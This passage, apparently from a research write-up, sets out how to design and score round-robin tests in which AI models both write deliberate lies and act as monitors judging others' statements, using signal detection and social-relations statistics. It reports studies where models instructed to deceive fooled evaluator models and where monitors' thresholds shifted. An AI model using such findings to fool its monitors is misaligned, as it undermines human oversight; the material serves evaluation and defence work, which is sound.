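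However, some of that extra spread may come from the small groups. Each player judged only four others, so a player's score as a judge depended heavily on who those four were. Suppose that everyone in a group of five is equally good at judging, and that judges are right 90% of the time about one transparent member and 50% of the time about the rest. The transparent member judges only the four who are hard to read and scores 50%. The others each judge the transparent member and three who are hard to read, and score 60%. The transparent member therefore appears to be a worse judge than the others, although all five are equally good.

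Combining many groups mostly removes this bias, because a group with a transparent member has above-average scores in both roles. But the players' scores still depend on one another, so the results are less certain than for the same number of unrelated people. In the extreme case where judges' scores differ only because of whom they faced, the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide. That wider margin includes zero for the 2012 correlation but not for the 2015 one. In a round-robin of 50 people the problem almost disappears, since one transparent liar would raise the others' scores by less than a percentage point.

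Other studies give less support to a shared skill at lying and detecting lies. Levine's 2016 round-robin study, according to its title in the references of Levine et al., found evidence for a transparent liar but none for a deception-general ability. Wright and colleagues mention two earlier studies, without live interaction, that found no link between lying well and detecting lies. Null results from samples of this size aren't decisive. Even with 50 people, a real correlation of −.35 would fail to reach statistical significance about three times in ten. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their own finding of a link had yet to be tested in other laboratories. Their two experiments make a shared skill plausible in live, competitive games, but larger groups would be needed to show that it isn't specific to that setting.

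### Friends and strangers

Friendship is an obvious place to look for pairing effects. For *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection*, Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues (2016) recruited 45 same-sex pairs of students who had become friends within the past month. One friend in each pair was recorded watching pleasant and distressing film clips, sometimes showing a genuine reaction and sometimes faking the opposite one. The other friend then watched the recordings and guessed which reactions were genuine. They did the same for a stranger, who was the recorded friend from another pair.

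Judges correctly read 61% of their friends' reactions and 48% of strangers'. This 13-point gap is a pairing effect. The same judges produced both figures and the strangers were other people's friends, so differences in the judges' general ability or in how readable the senders were can't explain the gap. Knowledge of a friend's life can't explain it either, because the judges saw only facial expressions. The gap is much larger than most estimates of how far judges differ in accuracy.

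The pairs came back five months later. The senders made new recordings, and the judges watched both these and the old ones. The researchers wanted to know whether friends had become better at reading each other and, if so, whether the judge or the sender had changed. They analysed 25 close friendships and 20 less close ones separately:

| Reactions judged correctly (%) | First recordings, at one month | First recordings, judged again at six months | New recordings, at six months |
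|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends judging the friend | 56 | 56 | 66 |
| Close friends judging a stranger | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| Less close friends judging the friend | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| Less close friends judging a stranger | 48 | 50 | 55 |

After five more months of friendship, close friends did no better on the old recordings but did better on the new ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that the senders had changed in some way that only a close friend could detect. If so, a pairing effect can grow because the sender's behavior changes, even though only one judge benefits.

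The evidence for this change is much weaker than that for the overall gap between friends and strangers. The rise from 56% to 66% was only marginally significant (p = .09), although a similar rise in accuracy at guessing whether the film clip was pleasant was clearer. Slightly more than half of the growth in close friends' advantage came from an unexpected fall in their accuracy with strangers, from 50% to 38%. At one month, less close friends judged each other more accurately than close friends did.

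Knowing the sender can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on the lie. In the same experiment, friends lost their advantage in guessing each other's feelings when the sender was faking, most of all when hiding an unpleasant feeling. Morris and colleagues also review research on couples, where greater confidence in reading a partner went with believing the partner more and judging less accurately. In a 1999 study, people said on camera that they found someone else attractive, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Their romantic partners judged these statements less accurately than strangers did, particularly when the truth threatened the relationship.

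Senders can also create a pairing effect on purpose. Morris and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which people recorded one message about four songs for two audiences. The message had to lead their friends to the right song and strangers to the wrong one. Most senders included details about themselves that only a friend would recognise as false, and a few used facial expressions that their friends already knew. A judge's success with such a message is weak evidence of how that judge would do with other senders.

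### What the overall size of pairing effects might be

Experiments on friends show that one kind of relationship matters, but not how much accuracy varies from pair to pair in general. Even among strangers, one person may read another unusually well for no obvious reason. Testing likely causes one at a time would miss most such effects. For example, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* tested whether judges treat speakers of their own gender differently and found no effect on whom they believed, which rules out one cause but leaves the total effect of pairing unknown.

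The large datasets have not supplied the total either. Volz and colleagues divided the variance among judges, senders and messages, but each judge saw a given sender only once, so any pairing effect can't be separated from chance. Suppose 31% of judges catch a certain lie. Every judge might have a 31% chance of catching it, or 31% of judges might be certain to catch that sender while the rest never would. With only one judgment from each judge, the two cases look the same.

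The small-group games don't have this problem, because in the 2015 version each player judged every other member of the group 16 times. But the analysis used each player's overall scores, so pairing effects could be one reason why judges' scores varied more than chance predicts. A player who read only one or two of their four opponents especially well would look like a better judge in general.

The round-robin of 50 people is better suited to the question. It contains 2,450 sender-judge pairs, nearly all with eight judgments. Eight judgments are far too few to measure any single pair, since chance alone gives each pair's accuracy a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. But a real standard deviation of about 5 points should be detectable across all the pairs. Levine et al. report how much senders and judges vary but do not estimate pairing effects. They offer the data to other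 researchers on reasonable request.

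## Designing a test in which every model plays both roles

A round-robin is easier to run with AI models than with people. A model can label thousands of statements, each in a fresh conversation, without getting tired or comparing one with the next. The main constraint is that there are few truly different models to test.

### Which models to include

Testers first have to decide whether they care only about the models in the test or want to draw conclusions about others. A company choosing among eight monitors cares only about those eight, which statisticians would call fixed. Someone asking whether AI models in general differ at lie detection treats the eight as a random sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats models as fixed because testers usually choose their judge models deliberately and don't mean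 to generalise to a population.

Estimating how much models vary in general requires testing many more of them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which three models rate language learners' writing. The estimated variance in the models' severity is 0.077, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Eight models would narrow the range, but not by enough. If testers measured eight judges perfectly and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard deviation among all similar judges could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 to 10 points. Narrowing that range requires more judges, however many statements each one labels.

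The answer also depends on which models the testers include. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks in which AI judges grade other models' answers. On one of them, MT-Bench, the reliability of a single judge's scores could not exceed 0.80 when the pool contained six current models. Adding three more judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, lowered that limit to 0.60. One very weak judge in a deception test could likewise make judge ability look far more important than it is among models that anyone would use as monitors. Testers should therefore set the inclusion criteria before they see any results.

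Models from the same developer may behave alike. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, found similar deception rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, although their capabilities differ. Testers therefore learn less about models in general from eight models by two developers than from eight models by eight developers. Including a few models from the same developer is still useful, because it lets testers check whether a model judges those models differently from models by other developers.

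### One group or two

In a full round-robin, eight models form 56 pairs, counting A lying to B and B lying to A separately. The alternative is to use some models only as senders and others only as judges. Four senders and four judges form just 16 pairs, which may be enough for a developer to choose which of four cheap monitors should watch four powerful models. *The Social-Relations Model for Asymmetric-Block-Design Data* is a tutorial on using the statistical software R to analyse data from two separate categories of participants, and covers yes-or-no outcomes.

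If each model plays only one role, testers can't estimate two correlations that Kenny defines. Generalized reciprocity is here the correlation between a model's success as a sender and its success as a judge, across all its partners. Dyadic reciprocity is whether, within a particular pair, B fools A unusually often if A fools B unusually often. A compromise is to divide eight models into two groups of four and have each model lie to and judge all four in the other group. This takes 32 sender-judge pairings and lets testers estimate both correlations, but it provides no results for pairs within a group.

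Self-pairings add eight combinations to the 56. Testers should include them to learn whether a model is a suitable monitor for copies of itself, but should leave them out of the averages. Suppose a model believes its own lies 40 percentage points more often than it believes anyone else's. Including the self-pairing would raise its averages as sender and as judge by 5 points each, making it look like a better liar and a more gullible judge than it is with other models.

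### Stored messages or live conversation

With stored messages, each sender writes its statements once and every judge labels the same text. If judge X catches a lie that judge Y labels as true, the difference can't come from the wording. In a live conversation, each pair produces its own text, so a lie may get past Y because Y is a poor judge or because the sender happened to write a better lie that time. With only one conversation per pair, testers can't separate a message effect from a pairing effect.

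However, stored messages don't test how well a judge asks questions, and the airport trial suggests that questioning can matter more than any difference in judges' ability to spot lies. The sender also can't react to its audience. Wright and colleagues worry more about the lack of interaction in laboratory studies than about low stakes or instructed lies, and note that only 9% of the studies in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 collection involved any real interaction.

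With present models, a test with live questioning might mostly measure which judges think to ask whether the model has just lied. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that asking this works extremely well, because models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it. Judges who ask could lose that advantage with more capable models that keep lying when questioned.

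A stored interview avoids much of this. Testers ask every sender the same follow-up questions, including whether it has just lied, and show every judge the full transcript. To measure questioning skill as well, they can run live conversations and then have all the judges read all the transcripts. If every judge catches more lies in the conversations that model X conducted, X asks good questions. If only X catches more, X is better at interpreting the answers.

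### What the senders write

Each sender should write equal numbers of truths and lies, because evaluators can't tell an able judge from a suspicious one using lies alone. The truths and lies should also cover the same topics. If a sender lied only about chemistry and told the truth only about history, evaluators couldn't tell whether judges were reacting to the lies or to the topic. In the 2015 game, Wright and colleagues had every player make a true and a false statement on each of eight topics.

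Each sender should write many statements, because some messages are easier to judge than others, and cover several topics, because it may be convincing on only some of them. All senders should receive the same facts and instructions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise caused by variation in a model's answers to one question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Comparing models on the same questions gives more precise results, because a hard question is hard for all of them.

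The sender must also know the truth, which testers can ensure by supplying invented facts. If they use general knowledge instead, they should first ask for the sender's answer, since a model with a mistaken belief may tell the truth while trying to lie. Models that know the answer may still lie with little commitment. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructed models to give false answers, then asked how likely those answers were to be true and how firmly the models would defend them. Average belief was low, between 0.05 and 0.12, but average commitment ranged from 0.21 to 0.52.

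### How many judges, senders and judgments

Levine et al. compare two designs that both have a sample size of 50. In the first, each of 50 judges interviews a different sender and makes one judgment, as in about 40% of the studies in a 2017 meta-analysis, for a total of 50 judgments. In the second, each of 50 judges labels 20 recorded messages, for a total of 1,000. If people are right 54% of the time, the standard error of average accuracy from chance alone is 7 percentage points in the first design and 1.6 in the second. The first design also can't separate sender, judge and pairing effects, because each judge hears only one sender and nobody else judges that sender.

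It also matters how many senders produced the 20 messages. Levine et al. repeatedly drew judgments from their round-robin of 50 people to simulate experiments of different shapes, each with 1,000 judgments in total:

| Senders | Judges | Standard deviation of average accuracy between experiments (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.8 |

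They recommend at least 500 judgments in total, and at least 20 senders with 50 judges to keep average accuracy within 10 points of its usual value.

This advice needs adapting for AI models. A single judge does fairly well in the simulations because people hardly differ in accuracy. Testers can't assume this of models, because they are trying to find out how much models differ. Running one model 50 times is also not equivalent to using 50 judges. Finally, Levine et al. wanted a stable overall average, whereas a test of deceivers and detectors needs a reliable score for each model.

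If J judges each label the same M messages from one sender, the error in that sender's average score has a variance of roughly

(pairing variance ÷ J) + (message variance ÷ M) + (chance variance ÷ (J × M))

Suppose accuracy is about 70%, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for pairing effects and 10 for message effects. With one judge and 80 messages, the standard error is 7.2 points. With one judge and 8,000 messages, it is still 5.0, because extra messages don't reduce the error from pairing effects. With seven judges and 80 messages, it falls to 2.9. Anand draws the same conclusion for benchmarks graded by AI judges, where adding test questions can't meet a target that is higher than one judge can reach.

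Running the same judge on the same message again usually helps least. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. They calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and running everything eight times raised the cost to 120 times the original but reduced the error by only another 5%.

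Judges still need to label each message more than once, because a single label can't show whether the verdict is a consistent reaction to the message or a random one. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate this random variation. Testers should also check that each repeated reply is newly generated. In Anand's study, a service that saved earlier replies at first returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

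A budget for eight models might look like this:

| Step | Calculation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Write statements | 8 senders × 20 topics × 1 truth and 1 lie × 2 versions | 640 |
| Judge each statement once | 640 statements × 8 judges | 5,120 |
| Repeat some judgments | 160 statements × 8 judges × 2 further runs | 2,560 |
| Total | | 8,320 |

The two versions of each statement show how much results vary when a sender writes from the same brief again. Each judge labels 80 statements from each sender, so a pair's accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. That is too imprecise to rank individual pairs, but the 56 pairs together should reveal pairing effects if those effects also have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The testers should divide the statements between at least two wordings of the judges' instructions, so that a low score isn't just the result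 of one wording.

The same 5,120 first judgments would also cover 16 models with 20 statements each. In the earlier example, the plausible range for the spread among judges would narrow from 3.3–10 points to 3.7–7.7, but the uncertainty due to chance in each pair's result would double. Testing 16 models is therefore better for learning about models in general, while testing eight is better for choosing among those eight. Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot first to find out which sources of variation are large.

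### Separating willingness from skill

A sender that refuses to lie will deceive few judges, even if it could lie well. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) ran into this problem in an early crossed test, reported in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*. The problem still applies, although the models they tested are long outdated.

GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 each served as both deceiver and evaluator, in all 16 combinations including self-pairings. The questions came from four subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. An evaluator first judged whether a proposed answer was correct. A deceiver then wrote an explanation arguing for the wrong verdict, and the evaluator read it and judged again, with no memory of its first response. The deception rate was the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong.

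The explanations cut GPT-3.5's accuracy as an evaluator from nearly 70% to about 20%, where guessing would have given 50%. More capable evaluators resisted slightly better. Surprisingly, more capable deceivers seemed less deceptive, with a correlation of −0.87 between a deceiver's own exam performance and its deception rate.

Heitkoetter and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5, the most capable of the four, was less willing to mislead. They labelled 480 explanations without knowing which model had written them, and found that GPT-3.5 had refused or failed to argue for the wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% to 5.5% for the Llama models. Without those cases, the correlation fell to −0.46, with an uncertainty of ±0.26. With only four deceivers, three of them from one family, this is weak evidence of a link between capability and deceptive skill. Newer results also suggest that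 there is no consistent relationship between capability and willingness to deceive. In *DecepEval*, when models were induced to deceive, the more capable ones generally did so less in tasks with software tools but slightly more in coding tasks.

The 2024 test had no truthful explanations, so it couldn't separate poor judgment from a habit of agreeing. Without any explanation, Llama-2 7B accepted 77% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, which is close to guessing. After reading misleading explanations, it accepted 10% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones. It followed the explanation almost every time, so it would probably have scored close to 100% if the explanations had been true. A bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect deceived Llama-2 7B more often than any model's argument, but was much less effective on GPT-3.5.

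Some of the deceivers may not have been lying. The prompt told them that the false verdict had "already been proven", and a model that couldn't answer the question itself had little reason to doubt this.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple way to record willingness. The researchers studied whether models would try to persuade a simulated user of harmful claims, and classified each reply as an attempt, no attempt or a refusal, whether or not the persuasion worked. An AI classifier agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of attempts and non-attempts, but it couldn't grade the strength of an attempt on a fine scale. GPT-4o refused 28% of the harmful requests when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Testers should therefore record refusals in live tests for each pair as well as for each sender.

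Before any judge sees a statement, someone who doesn't know which model wrote it should classify it as an outright false claim, a hedge, a refusal, or the truth told despite instructions to lie. Testers can then report how often each model attempted the lie and how often its attempts succeeded. Suppose two models both fool judges in 80% of their attempts, but one attempts 96% of its assigned lies and the other 84%. Their overall success rates are 77% and 67%, and they differ only because the first model attempted more of the lies.

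If a sender refuses the hardest lies and keeps the easy ones, the comparison is still unfair after the refusals are dropped. Wright and colleagues raise a similar objection to letting people choose when to lie, since people may choose only subjects they can lie about confidently. Testers should therefore compare skill on the briefs that every sender attempted. If they repeat a request until a model complies, they should count the earlier refusals.

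Judges can fail to answer too. Some of Anand's judges returned blank replies because their reasoning used up the output limit before they gave a verdict. Testers should record a blank as missing, since counting it as "true" would make the judge look credulous and counting it as "lie" would make it look suspicious.

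## Scoring the results: accuracy, belief and bias

A crossed test produces thousands of verdicts, and testers have to reduce them to a score for each model or pair. The choice of score determines which effects they can find, because two monitors can look very different on one score and nearly identical on another.

### Percentage believed and percentage correct

On a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, the percentage of statements believed measures a judge's credulity or a sender's credibility, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts were right. Percentage correct does, but it doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes were believing lies or disbelieving truths. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) notes that suspicion makes people less accurate about truths and more accurate about lies, and that the two changes cancel out. An experimenter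 who looked only at percentage correct would therefore conclude that suspicion has no effect.

Across 207 groups of judges, Bond and DePaulo found that the groups that caught more lies also accepted fewer truths (r = −.53). They concluded that studies, too, differ mainly in how readily the judges called something a lie, and much less in how well the judges told lies from truths. AI judges show a similar pattern in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026). Depending on which theory of deception guided the judges, their accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%, while the share of statements they called true ranged from 32% to 88%.

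### Separating ability from threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, gives ability and bias a score each. It assumes that every statement looks suspicious to some degree, and that a judge calls a statement a lie when its suspiciousness passes a threshold. Lies look more suspicious than truths on average, but the two overlap. Ability is the distance between the average lie and the average truth, and bias is the position of the threshold:

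d' = z(lies caught) − z(truths wrongly called lies)

c = −½ × [z(lies caught) + z(truths wrongly called lies)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A judge who guesses has a d' of 0, and the average in Bond and DePaulo's collection was 0.24. A positive c means that the judge leans towards belief, and a negative c towards suspicion. The sign is worth checking in published work. Wright and colleagues describe it the other way round, but their results fit the convention used here, since their judges had an average c of −0.086 and called only 46.7% of statements true.

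Suppose judge A catches 30% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of truths. Its d' is −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76. Judge B catches 70% of lies and flags 40% of truths:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 30% | 70% |
| Truths wrongly called lies | 10% | 40% |
| d' | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| c | 0.90 | −0.14 |
| Accuracy when half the statements are lies | 60% | 65% |
| Accuracy when 1% of the statements are lies | 89% | 60% |

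B is 5 points more accurate than A on a balanced test, but nearly all of that lead comes from its threshold for calling a statement a lie. If A's threshold were lowered until it flagged 40% of truths, as B does, it would catch 69% of lies. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures might replace A when lowering its threshold would be enough.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two real models that differ in this way. They scored 65% and 64% on a test of when to use a software tool, with accuracy averaged over the cases where the tool was needed and those where it wasn't. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers could also change a model's readiness to act by adjusting its internal activity or retraining it, with no significant change in its ability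 to tell the two kinds of case apart. They didn't test lie detection, but the result suggests that a monitor with a bad threshold may be easier to fix than one with a low d'.

A monitor's threshold can also shift with what the monitor reads. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked another model's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks it had supposedly made. When the reviews weren't labelled by restaurant, adding this account lowered the checkers' accuracy from 80% to 70%. They still caught almost every bad recommendation, but they wrongly rejected 60% of the good ones, up from 39%. Their d' hardly fell at any level of detail, so Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the threshold. The change in threshold is clear, but the evidence that ability stayed the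 same is weaker. The checkers caught at least 99% of errors throughout, and at that level tiny differences change d' a lot. For example, catching 99.99% of errors instead of 99.9% would raise it by 0.6.

Even a d' from the middle of the range assumes that lies and truths vary equally in how suspicious they look. If lies varied 1.5 times as much, the same judge could have a d' of 0.76 when it flagged 10% of truths and 0.41 when it flagged 40%. Testers can check this assumption by asking each judge for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and trying several cut-offs. If two judges catch the same share of lies at every false-alarm rate, they are equally good at telling lies from truths.

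The criterion c measures a judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between the average lie and the average truth in one test, so a test with more blatant lies would give a different c even if the judge's threshold didn't change. Dong and colleagues warn against comparing c across benchmarks with different mixes of examples. This problem doesn't arise when comparing judges who label the same stored messages.

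Some apparent bias may also be a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four models, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "No". Testers could check for this in a deception test by asking "Is this statement true?" half the time and "Is this statement a lie?" the other half.

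### The same two scores for senders

Testers can apply both formulas to a sender by counting how judges label its statements. The sender's d' is then its detectability, and its c is its credibility. Take two senders with these invented results:

| | Sender P | Sender Q |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that judges catch | 60% | 20% |
| Truths that judges call lies | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy of judges on a balanced test | 55% | 55% |
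| d' (detectability) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| c (credibility) | −0.13 | 1.06 |

Percentage correct doesn't distinguish P from Q. A count of successful lies makes Q look like a far better liar, because judges believe nearly everything Q writes and accept 80% of its lies. But Q's lies are easier to tell from its truths than P's are. If judges were suspicious enough of Q to flag half its truths, as they do with P, they would catch 67% of its lies.

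Testers should calculate d' for each pair and then average the results, because combining verdicts from judges with different thresholds makes a sender look harder to read. If judges A and B from the earlier example both judged the same sender, together they would flag 50% of lies and 25% of truths as lies, giving a d' of 0.67, lower than either judge's own.

### How the share of true statements changes accuracy

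Because people lean towards belief, they are usually right about truths more often than about lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of statements, as a formula by Hee Sun Park and Levine describes:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies on average. At those rates, people would score 47% on a test with only lies, 54% on a balanced test and 61% on a test with only truths, with no change in skill. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of truths in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths in all three, with an average correlation of .61.

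The familiar 54% accuracy figure therefore comes mainly from balanced tests. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection, 343 judged exactly half lies and half truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses that collection to examine truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of this 50–50 split. The split matters because, as Levine points out, most communication outside the laboratory is honest.

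Changing the share of true statements can also reverse the ranking of two judges. As that share increases from 0% to 100%, judge A's accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, while the more suspicious judge B's falls from 70% to 60%. They are equally accurate when 57% of statements are true. B is more accurate below that point and A above it, although they are about equally good at telling lies from truths.

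If monitors A and B each read 10,000 statements, of which 100 (1%) are lies, A catches 30 lies and raises 990 false alarms, while B catches 70 lies and raises 3,960 false alarms. A is more accurate than B, but a monitor that called every statement true would be more accurate than both, at 99%. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a monitor by how bad its mistakes are. B catches 40 more lies than A but raises 2,970 more false alarms, so B is better only if a missed lie is more than about 74 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the statements were lies, B would be better as long as a missed lie was more than three-quarters as bad as a false alarm.

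Changing the proportion of lies can change accuracy, but it doesn't change d' if the judge still catches the same share of lies and mislabels the same share of truths. An AI judge that labels each statement in a fresh conversation can't notice that lies are rare, but it may become less suspicious if told so in its instructions. Testers should therefore give every judge the same information about how common lies are.

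### Why wins are a poor substitute

In a game, the simplest score is how often each player wins, but a win rate depends on the rules as well as the players. Suppose a liar wins only if five lies in a row succeed. A liar whose lies each succeed 90% of the time wins 59% of games, while one whose rate is 80% wins 33%. A 10-point difference in the success rate of each lie produces a 26-point difference in win rate, and that gap would change if the game were longer or shorter. Win rates also depend on the number of judges. If each judge independently picks out the liar 60% of the time and the majority decides, three judges succeed in 65% of games and seven succeed in 71%.

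Some rules also hide a judge's bias completely. When every player must vote someone out of the game, a trusting judge and a suspicious one may cast the same vote, since each only has to choose the player who seems least honest. How trusting they are can't affect the result, although it would matter a great deal if they worked as monitors and had to decide whether to raise an alarm. A liar can also survive such a vote because an honest player looked worse.

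Win rates also discard data. A game with 20 statements and three judges produces 60 verdicts but only one result, and after 100 games a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 60 verdicts aren't fully independent, because players react to what others have said, but they show which lies fooled which judges. Testers who use a game should record whether each statement was false and ask every judge for a verdict on it.

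### False pairing effects near 0% and 100%

Percentages can also make ordinary differences between models look like pairing effects. Here two judges, one weaker and one stronger, label lies from two senders, and the figures are again invented:

| Lies caught | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing sender | 50% | 80% |
| Clumsy sender | 90% | 97% |

The stronger judge is 30 points ahead with the convincing sender and only 7 points ahead with the clumsy one. The second gap is smaller because the weaker judge already scores 90% with the clumsy sender, which leaves little room for improvement, and not because the stronger judge has a special talent for catching the convincing sender. An analyst who adds up each model's general tendency in percentage points would predict 103% for the stronger judge with the clumsy sender. The real figure is about 6 points lower, and the analyst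 would record that difference as a pairing effect.

The problem disappears when the analyst uses odds, meaning the number of lies caught for every lie missed. In the top row the odds are 1 and 4, and in the bottom row they are 9 and 36. The stronger judge has four times the odds of the weaker one with either sender. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which turns this multiplication into addition:

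| Logit of lies caught | Weaker judge | Stronger judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing sender | 0.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Clumsy sender | 2.20 | 3.58 | 1.39 |

On this scale there is no pairing effect. The z scale behind d' stretches the ends of the range in much the same way. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, d' correlated at .999 with a measure based on odds and at .988 with percentage correct, so the choice of measure made almost no difference. Human accuracy mostly stays between 40% and 70%, well away from both ends. The choice matters more for AI models, some of which catch nearly everything, such as the checkers in Chen and colleagues' test.

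Neither scale can handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, because the result would be infinite. A common solution, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, is to add half a success and one trial:

corrected rate = (lies caught + 0.5) ÷ (number of lies + 1)

After the correction, a judge that catches all 40 of a sender's lies has a rate of 98.8%. The corrected rate depends on how many lies the test includes, so catching 10 out of 10 gives only 95.5%. Testers should therefore use the same number of lies and truths for every pair, and apply the correction to all pairs.

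Stretching the ends of the scale also magnifies chance differences there. With 40 lies, catching 40 instead of 39 raises the corrected logit by 1.12, while catching 21 instead of 20 raises it by only 0.10. A single lucky verdict near the ends can therefore look like a large pairing effect. The best protection is to run a small pilot and adjust the difficulty of the statements until few pairs score close to 0% or 100%.

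Some pairing effects appear on every scale. If judge X catches more of one sender's lies than judge Y does, but fewer of another sender's, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove the reversal. When there are enough verdicts to rule out chance, a reversal is much stronger evidence of a pairing effect than a lead that shrinks as both judges' scores approach 100%.

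## Estimating sender, judge and pairing effects

Once testers have a score for every sender with every judge, they can estimate how much of the spread comes from each source. The social relations model treats each score as a sum:

score = mean + sender effect + judge effect + pairing effect + noise

If the score is the percentage of lies that the judge believes, a positive sender effect means that judges believe a model's lies more often than average, and a positive judge effect means that the model believes more lies than average when it is the judge. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the same pair repeated the test. The same sum works for other scores, such as d' or a logit.

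### The variances and covariances

Each of the four effects has a variance, and two covariances describe how the effects go together:

| Quantity | What it measures when the score is lies believed |
|---|---|
| Sender variance | How much models differ in getting their lies past judges in general |
| Judge variance | How much models differ in believing lies in general |
| Pairing variance | How far pairs depart from what the two general tendencies predict |
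| Noise variance | How much a pair's score changes from one run to the next |
| Sender–judge covariance | Whether models that fool others are themselves easy to fool |
| Pair covariance | Whether A fools B unusually often when B fools A unusually often |

The sender–judge covariance is negative if good liars are also good at spotting lies, because the models whose lies are believed most often believe the fewest lies themselves. The pair covariance is positive if two models with similar styles see through each other, or if they fool each other. It is negative if A understands B better than B understands A, since A's lies to B then succeed more often than usual and B's lies to A succeed less often.

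*Statistical analyses for round robin interaction data* (Gill and Swartz, 2001) adds a covariance between the noise in the two directions of a pair. In its example, eight people talked in pairs, and each person's score was the percentage of time they spoke. When one person happened to talk more than usual, the other tended to talk less, so the covariance was strongly negative. In a test with stored messages, A's lies to B and B's lies to A are separate texts with separate verdicts, so testers can leave this covariance out.

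### Correcting for the missing self-pairings

In a round-robin without self-pairings, a model's raw average is slightly wrong even if there is no noise. Suppose four models play both roles and judges believe 60% of lies on average. The true sender effects of A, B, C and D are +12, +4, −4 and −12 points, and their true judge effects are −6, 0, +2 and +4. With no pairing effects or noise, B believes 60 + 12 + 0 = 72% of A's lies, and the full results are:

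| Lies believed (%) | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Sender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | – | 72 | 74 | 76 | 74.0 |
| Sender B | 58 | – | 66 | 68 | 64.0 |
| Sender C | 50 | 56 | – | 60 | 55.3 |
| Sender D | 42 | 48 | 50 | – | 46.7 |
| Judge's average | 50.0 | 58.7 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 60.0 |

A's average as a sender should be 72 and D's should be 48, but the table gives 74 and 46.7 because neither judges its own lies. Leaving out A, the most suspicious judge, raises A's average, and leaving out D, the most credulous, lowers D's. The judges' averages are off for the same reason. Judge A scores 50 instead of 54 because its average leaves out its own lies, which are the most convincing.

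With n models, the raw averages are

average as sender = mean + sender effect − judge effect ÷ (n − 1)

average as judge = mean + judge effect − sender effect ÷ (n − 1)

where both effects belong to the same model. These are two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives the formula published by Malloy (2022), in *ARRMA*, among others:

sender effect = [(n − 1)² ÷ (n(n − 2))] × average as sender + [(n − 1) ÷ (n(n − 2))] × average as judge − [(n − 1) ÷ (n − 2)] × mean

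With four models, the three weights are 1.125, 0.375 and 1.5. A's sender effect is 1.125 × 74 + 0.375 × 50 − 1.5 × 60 = 12, and D's is 1.125 × 46.7 + 0.375 × 68 − 1.5 × 60 = −12, as they should be. Swapping the two averages gives the judge effect, which for A is 1.125 × 50 + 0.375 × 74 − 1.5 × 60 = −6.

The correction shrinks as the group grows. With eight models, a model's raw average is off by a seventh of its effect in the other role. If the senders and judges are separate groups, no cell is empty and the raw averages need no correction.

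### Where one odd pair goes

Now suppose judge A has a blind spot for D's lies and believes 66% of them instead of 42%. Nothing else changes, so the true pairing effect is 24 points. The formulas spread those points over four places:

| Estimate | Change (points) |
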